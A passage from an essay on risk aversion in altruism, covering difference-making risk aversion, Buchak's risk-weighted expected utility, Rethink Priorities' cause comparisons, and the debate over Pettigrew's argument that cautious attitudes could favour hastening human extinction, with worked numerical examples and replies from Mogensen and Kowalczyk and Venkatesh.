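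Both might say they give this way because they are risk-averse. Applying the square root to the good that each person's own gift does shows how well this explanation fits. Suppose Mustafa's $1,000 has an even chance of doing 100 units of good or none through bednets, and an independent even chance of doing 96 or none through deworming. Giving it all to bednets has an expected value of 50 and a certainty equivalent of 25. Splitting it evenly has an expected value of 49 and a certainty equivalent of about 36, mostly because the chance of achieving nothing falls from 50% to 25%. For Evie, a chance p of doing an amount of good V has an expected value of pV but a certainty equivalent of only p²V. For her gift to match one sure unit of good, preventing extinction would have to be worth 10⁴⁸ units, whereas a risk-neutral donor would require only 10²⁴.

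Greaves and colleagues point out that neither explanation works if the donors are averse to risk in how good the world is. Thousands of other people fund both of Mustafa's charities, so how he divides $1,000 hardly changes that risk. Evie's gift slightly lowers the chance of a terrible outcome, which we might expect a cautious person to like. The two donors instead dislike risk in the difference they themselves make, meaning how much better things go if they act than if they do nothing.

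The trouble with this attitude is that it ignores what would have happened anyway. In a case that Greaves and colleagues call "Swap and sweeten", a fair coin decides how good the world will be, and an agent can do nothing or choose A or B:

| Option | Goodness if heads | Goodness if tails | Difference made if heads | Difference made if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
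| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 | 20 + x |

For any positive x, B stochastically dominates A. Both guarantee at least 10 and give an even chance of at least 20, but only B can reach 20 + x. Anyone who cares about how good the world is should choose B, even if they are averse to risk in that goodness. For an agent averse to risk in the difference they make themselves, A is a sure 10 and B is an even chance of 20 + x or nothing. Under the square root, the certainty equivalent of B is a quarter of the higher amount, (20 + x)/4, which is less than 10 whenever x is below 20. (A footnote in the working paper mistakenly puts the threshold at 2.5.) With x at 19, B does 19.5 units of good on average, but the agent deducts a premium of 9.75 and chooses A. This choice lowers the world's better outcome from 39 to 20 and leaves its worse outcome at 10.

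Insurance has the same structure as B. The homeowner who would pay $2,600 to cover a 1% chance of losing $200,000 is buying something that makes no difference 99 times in 100. If she considered only the difference the policy makes, it would look like a lottery ticket with an average payout of $2,000, and on the exponential curve that fits her price, she would pay only about $1,570 for it. People don't generally think about insuring their homes this way. Work to prevent a catastrophe also usually turns out to have been unnecessary, and it too looks like a reckless gamble to anyone who ignores the risk of the catastrophe itself.

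The same preferences can make a group of donors do worse for certain. Rio and Renzo can each choose Safe, which saves two lives but does harm equivalent to losing x lives, or Risky, which has an even chance of saving four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that if both go ahead, exactly one succeeds. Under the square root, each man values Risky at one life, which is its average of two minus a risk premium of one, so he prefers Safe as long as x is less than 1. If x is 0.9, both choose Safe and together do the equivalent of saving 2.2 lives, when by both choosing Risky they would have saved four for certain.

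Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat of goodness, and argue that truly benevolent people could not be prone to it. Groups can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as false beliefs about what the others will do, but Rio and Renzo agree on all the facts and could foresee the better outcome. The problem would disappear if they cared about risk in what they achieve together, although it is then unclear why the group should include only two people.

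This second argument is less secure than the one from stochastic dominance, as its authors partly concede. They describe another pair, one risk-neutral about the total number of lives saved and the other risk-averse about it, whose choices together also lead to an outcome that is worse however the coin lands. Neither cares about making a difference personally. This could mean either that benevolence requires everybody to have the same attitude to risk, perhaps neutrality, or that collective defeat doesn't prove a lack of benevolence. If the latter is true, Rio and Renzo's failure is also weaker evidence that they lack benevolence.

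### Wanting one's life to matter

Some donors understand all this and still want their own gifts to achieve something. Greaves and colleagues suggest that such people may be looking for meaning in their lives. Someone who gives to a malaria charity for decades can expect to have saved children who would otherwise have died, while someone who gives the same amount to prevent extinction will almost certainly have made the sacrifice for nothing. It seems reasonable for a donor to mind that.

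The paper doesn't claim that caring about the difference one makes is immoral, since people can have reasons other than benevolence. But it argues that most donors who care about this wanted to find meaning *through* benevolence. If their preferences work against benevolence, acting on them is a strange way to live a benevolent life, which the paper calls a "semi-egoistic halfway house". In one example, Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save six people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. A wish to make the biggest difference would have Jon hoping for the severe landslide, yet nobody would hope for a worse illness in order to win back more years through treatment.

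This answer seems right for donors who say they want to do the most good. It has less force against someone who openly wants both a better world and a life that visibly helped somebody, and who will give up some of the first for the second. Such a person isn't confused, but their risk premium serves their own wish and reduces the help that people in need can expect to receive.

Risk-neutral donors can also accept a practical argument for caution. In a report on splitting gifts between charities, Snowden (2015) rejects altruistic risk aversion for a single gift but allows that some caution in the short term may keep a donor from losing the motivation to give. Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, expects that most of them would quit after a year if they took as much risk with their grants as with their investments. A donor who makes risky grants that do 12 units of good a year but gives up after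 two years does 24 units in total, while one who makes safer grants that do 10 units a year for a decade does 100.

Lewars's own advice on risky grants needs support of this kind. If each grant has a 4% chance of a big success, a rate borrowed from venture capital, a donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of no big success. Lewars, who runs a fund of the kind recommended, therefore suggests giving through funds that make many grants. But a thousand donors who each make five such grants can expect about 200 big successes between them, regardless of which donors fund them. The 82% chance of having no big success matters to a donor's morale, but for the people the grants are meant to help, a better reason to use a fund is that its staff may choose better projects.

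Some people who say they are risk-averse about a cause actually doubt the estimates of how much good it does. Greaves and colleagues set aside people who reject the claim that reducing extinction risk does more expected good than global health. If Evie thinks the true chance is a thousandth of the figure she has heard, her expected value is a thousand times lower and her risk premium may be zero, as it was for the pessimist who thought heads had a 38% chance. Evidence about the odds could change her mind, but an argument about attitudes to risk wouldn't address her doubt.

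Others dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. This causes the same problem when people apply it to the difference they each make. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds 100 in an unknown mix, and one ball will be drawn from each. Bussaba and Rochana each pick an urn. Bussaba saves ten lives if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana saves ten if the ball from hers is red, but a win on the unknown urn saves slightly more. Both prefer the urn with known odds, so exactly one of them wins and together they save ten. If both had picked the unknown urn, one of them would still have been certain to win, and they would have saved slightly more.

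## Giving worse outcomes extra weight, and what this implies for extinction risk

The cautious planner on the island took the square root of the number of lives saved, so each further life added less to the score than the one before. Under Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, a planner can be cautious and still value a hundred lives a hundred times as much as one, because the caution comes from giving worse outcomes extra weight.

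To apply the rule, list a gamble's outcomes from worst to best and call their goodness u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The gamble's value is

REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

where P₂ is the chance of getting at least u₂, P₃ is the chance of getting at least u₃, and r is the risk function, which turns each chance into a weight between 0 and 1. The worst outcome counts in full, because the gamble always delivers at least that much. Each improvement on it then counts according to the weight of the chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p^1.5, every improvement that is less than certain gets a weight below its probability, and the person is cautious. A sure amount is worth exactly itself, so the formula gives the certainty equivalent directly, in units of goodness:

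| Gamble | Expected value | Certainty equivalent with p^1.5 | Risk premium | Share of expected value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of 100 | 90 | 85.4 | 4.6 | 5% |
| 50% chance of 100 | 50 | 35.4 | 14.6 | 29% |
| 10% chance of 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 68% |
| 1% chance of 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% |

The premium is largest for the even chance, but it takes up a growing share of the expected value as the chance shrinks. A one-in-a-million chance of doing good is worth only a thousandth of its expected value.

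Doubling every outcome doubles this premium, whereas with a smooth utility curve it roughly quadruples a small premium. Rabin's argument about small bets therefore doesn't apply to this rule. Someone who applies p^1.5 to single bets, and values each dollar equally over these sums, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 but accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,900.

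The best-known reason to give worse outcomes extra weight is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires 11% of the utility of $1 million to exceed 10% of the utility of $5 million, and the second requires the opposite, so no utility curve fits both. Buchak's rule can fit both, as Mogensen (2024) explains in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, because it gives more weight to a drop from 100% to 99% in the chance of winning than to a drop from 11% to 10%. Defenders of expected utility can reply that the regret of giving up a sure $1 million is part of the outcome.

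Buchak doesn't think everyone should be cautious. In a 2019 lecture at the Global Priorities Institute, she described the risk function as a trade-off between prudence, which keeps things from going too badly, and venturesomeness, which leaves some chance of their going very well. A wide range of trade-offs is reasonable, but refusing ever to cross a street is too cautious. According to Mogensen, she puts the limit of reasonable caution close to caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half. If the risk function is a power curve, that limit corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6, so an exponent of 1.5 is well within the reasonable range.

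### Splitting gifts and backing long shots

Suppose a donor has $200 to give to two charities, and $100 given to either has an even chance of doing 1 or 2 units of good. Giving everything to one charity does either 2 or 4 units, which is worth 2.71 if a chance p of doing better gets weight p^1.5. An even split is worth 2.77 if the charities' results are independent, and 3 if exactly one of them is sure to do well. Buchak concludes that a cautious donor should split, even if that lowers expected value somewhat, as long as nothing else in the world is uncertain.

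The case for splitting donations between charities often fails once we account for the rest of the world. If one charity protects people against an existing danger, the cautious choice is to give it everything. If other donors already favour one charity, a cautious donor should give everything to the other, since that hedges the donors' combined bet. When there is enough uncertainty about everything else, Tarsney's result applies, and the donor should choose the charity with the higher expected value. The rule therefore gives Mustafa, who wanted to split $1,000 between bednets and deworming, little reason to do so unless he applies it only to the difference he makes himself.

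Buchak compares three programmes with the same expected value. One does a little good almost for certain, as a health charity might. Another slightly lowers the chance of a disaster, and the third slightly raises the chance of a triumph, such as settling other planets. Suppose disaster is worth −100, ordinary life 0 and triumph 100, disaster and triumph each have a 5% chance, and each programme adds 1 unit of expected good. With the risk-averse weighting p^1.5, lowering the chance of disaster is worth 1.47, the steady programme 1.02 and raising the chance of triumph 0.35. A risk-seeking person would rank them in the opposite order. Surprisingly, the steady programme doesn't come first in either case. Only ambiguity aversion, the dislike of not knowing the odds, can put it first.

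Preventing extinction is therefore like buying insurance. Suppose humanity's survival is worth 100 and extinction 0, and a project raises the chance of survival from 90% to 91%. A risk-neutral person values the project at 1. With a risk function of p², a 90% chance of survival is worth 81 and a 91% chance is worth 82.81, so the project is worth 1.81. The extra 0.81 is the fall in the risk premium, from 9 to 8.19. A donor who applied p² only to the difference the project makes, a 1% chance of gaining 100, would value it at 0.01. The insurance argument also requires survival to be the likely outcome. If the project raised the chance of survival from 10% to 11%, its value under p² would be 0.21, less than the risk-neutral value of 1.

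Actual estimates are less tidy. Laura Duffy's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, compares causes under several kinds of risk aversion. The scores below come from its November 2023 revision, which changed some figures but not the pattern. Each score expresses the good or harm per $1,000 as a power of ten, so 3 means about 1,000 units of good and −3 means about 1,000 units of harm. The units differ between columns, so scores are comparable only within a column. The effects of the two projects against existential catastrophe last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

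| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to bad states of the world | The same, with strong ambiguity aversion | Averse to risk in the difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, high-risk project | 5.0 | 4.3 | −4.2 | −5.3 |
| Existential risk, conservative project | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −3.8 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

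Aversion to bad states of the world leaves both existential-risk projects ahead, but the high-risk project's lead over the hen campaigns shrinks from about 80 times to about 16. Rethink Priorities explains that hens probably suffer so much already that the rule gives extra value to helping them. Extinction is only one of the bad outcomes that get extra weight. The high-risk project does badly under ambiguity aversion because it could make a catastrophe more likely.

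The last column reverses the order of the causes, and even slight risk aversion is enough to do this. Someone who wants at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up a certain 10 would fund none of the existential projects, though that preference corresponds to an exponent of only 1.3 on a power curve. If the projects' effects last 100 to 1,000 years instead, they are about as good as the hen campaigns for a risk-neutral donor and worse than them for one who is averse to bad states. Many of the inputs are guesses, and the model leaves out the possibility that a long future would contain terrible suffering.

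### A future that could go very badly

The insurance argument assumes that survival is good. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, drops that assumption. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to make it a good one. He measures goodness in years of extraordinarily happy human life, and counts extreme misery as exactly as bad as extreme happiness is good. Ten billion people living for a billion years then give 10¹⁹ units, positive or negative:

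| Future | Goodness | Probability | Weight with p^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁵ | about 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 0.01 | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A donor can support a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻⁵, or a Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount through a painless end to humanity. The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund is much better in expected value, adding about a billion units, because the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one.

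With p^1.5, misery gets almost five times as much weight as happiness. The expected value of the future is about 10¹⁴ units, but its certainty equivalent is about −10¹², so the risk premium is larger than the expected value. Extinction, worth 10⁴ units, ranks above carrying on, so the Quiet End Foundation ranks first, then doing nothing, then the Happy Future Fund.

The rule multiplies the weight of misery by only 1.5, while it divides the weight of happiness by more than 300. What drives the result is mostly neglect of a small chance of something wonderful. The ranking flips at an exponent of about 1.41, and this point moves with the assumed chance of misery:

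| Chance of the long miserable future | Exponent at which hastening extinction becomes better |
|---|---|
| One in a million | about 1.20 |
| One in ten million (Pettigrew's figure) | about 1.41 |
| One in 100 million | about 1.94 |
| One in a billion | none within reason |

Pettigrew shows that, for exponents of 1.5 or more, changing the chance of extinction doesn't make the Happy Future Fund the better option, but changing the value of the happy future might. If art, science and other achievements made that future about three times as good without making misery any worse, the fund would rank higher again at 1.5, although at 1.6 even an eightfold increase would not be enough. The chance of the happy future also matters a great deal. Someone who puts it at 10%, and misery at a hundredth of that, would need an exponent of about 3 before extinction looked better, which is higher than Buchak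 considers reasonable.

In the abstract of the version that *The Monist* published in 2024, Pettigrew offers the argument "as a challenge to longtermism". He isn't advising anyone to fund efforts to cause human extinction, and he ends the earlier paper by admitting that he doesn't know what to conclude.

The donor in the model also has too few options. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) point out in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* that someone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to raise the chance of better futures than the chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. In Pettigrew's model, the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of misery by about 10⁻¹². With p^1.5, working against the causes of misery would do as much good with a reduction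 about six-tenths as large, because it doesn't give up any chance of happiness.

A peaceful extinction is also unlikely. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, with no accidental births. The realistic ways to hasten extinction, such as preparing for a great war or warming the planet, would also make a miserable future more likely if some people survived. This reply seems to defeat the practical conclusion, but it doesn't show that a cautious person should value survival in itself.

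Others will say that the conclusion discredits the rule. Part of the case for the rule is that it fits the choices of ordinarily cautious people, and few of them would want to end the world over a one-in-ten-million chance of misery when great happiness was a hundred times more likely. But maximising expected value also has startling consequences at this scale. On Pettigrew's figures, it favours raising the chance of the long happy future by one in 100 billion over saving a million young children from a fatal illness. The problem may be adding up welfare over a billion years, which both rules do here.

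An example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh is more damaging, because it needs no astronomical numbers. A nearby planet has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia worth 100 and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100. With p², this gamble is worth −2, so a cautious person would rather the planet stayed empty, which is worth 0. Humanity has decided on its own extinction for the same reason. It can go extinct now and leave the other planet to the gamble, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting it keep that planet empty too. Waiting should help, because it replaces a gamble worth −2 with an even chance of that gamble or 0. Yet the rule values waiting at −15.5 and so recommends extinction now.

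This happens because the new middle outcome changes the ranks of the others. The weight of utopia falls from 0.49 to about 0.12, while the weight of dystopia falls only from 0.51 to about 0.28. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to abandon the rule. It is at least a serious drawback, since caution leads the person to give up a chance to avoid a risk.

### Choosing for other people

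So far the argument applies only to donors who are cautious themselves. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with an example of eight climbers roped together. Their leader has to decide whether to attempt a dangerous stretch where they will all fall if she does. All eight agree on the odds and on how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. She has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that people choosing for a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members.

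Buchak had already proposed a Risk Principle for choices on behalf of one person, under which we should use that person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. Mogensen's 2022 working paper, an earlier version of *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes Buchak's example of an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave mild or moderate pain in either case. If we don't know how the acquaintance feels about risk, Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. Since we don't know how future people feel about risk either, she infers that we should be very cautious on their behalf, and applies this to climate policy.

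Pettigrew finds the principle too strict, because a one-in-a-million chance that somebody is extremely cautious shouldn't determine the choice. He would combine the likely attitudes of the people affected, giving extra weight to the cautious ones, but only where the choice could harm someone. Most people are risk-averse and probably will be in the future, so even a risk-neutral donor may have to use a cautious risk function when deciding about extinction.

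The climbing example may give this view little support. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a more natural explanation is that the leader shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. Consent would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's general attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also see no principled reason to give complaints about excessive risk more weight than complaints about excessive caution. Future people can't consent to either policy, so consent doesn't settle the question of extinction. But if consent explains the climbing example, the example doesn't show that we owe future people a cautious risk function.

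Mogensen grants that we may owe people respect for their attitudes to risk, but denies that Pettigrew's method shows this respect. In an example from the 2022 working paper, Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5, and a coin toss would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Both weight a probability p of the better outcome by p². The toss is worth a quarter of 11, or 2.75, to each of them, so both would rather keep their 5. Pettigrew's method adds up everyone's welfare before accounting for risk. The total is certain to rise from 10 to 11, so the method ranks the toss higher even though both people reject it.

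Pettigrew accepts that a rule for maximising total welfare can override what everyone prefers. In a 2023 reply that Mogensen discusses, Pettigrew adds that only the choice of a risk function needs justifying to the people affected, because utilitarian ethics already settles how good the outcomes are. Mogensen answers with a case where two people both prefer one of two options, though total welfare is the same under each. Every risk function then treats the options as equal, so we can't defend going against their wishes by appealing to the risk function they share. This seems right, and it is a problem for Pettigrew, because respect for other people's attitudes is a reason to be cautious on their behalf but is hard to combine with the purely outcome-based ethics of the longtermists he wants to challenge.

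The obvious solution is to work out what each person's prospects are worth to that person and then combine the results. This works for the climbers, who all exist whatever the leader does, but not for future people, whose existence depends on our choices. Mogensen argues that someone who never exists has no level of welfare, not even zero, so a gamble in which she might never exist has no definite value for her. If we considered only people who are certain to exist, the duty would have almost no bearing on the far future.

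Another option is to value each possible population's prospects on the assumption that it will exist, and then apply the risk function across the populations. In one of Mogensen's cases, this method lowers the value of a gamble from 6.67 to about 4.56 just because one of its outcomes gains an extra person whose life is worth living. The extra person gives two outcomes the same population, so the method merges them and deducts for risk twice, first within that population's prospects and then across populations, instead of once.

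Our choices can also affect what attitudes to risk future people have. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a prospective parent who could have a child now, with equal chances of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory one. The first child would grow up cautious and the second bold. If the parent should defer to the attitude of whichever child they have, either choice turns out to be wrong, because the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the bold child's favours the gamble.

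Pettigrew anticipates part of this problem and says that we should at least refuse a risk if we would refuse it on behalf of every population that might exist. This fallback is sensible, but it requires future people to be more than somewhat cautious. On his numbers, every possible population would need a combined exponent above about 1.41, or above about 1.94 if the chance of misery were one in 100 million.
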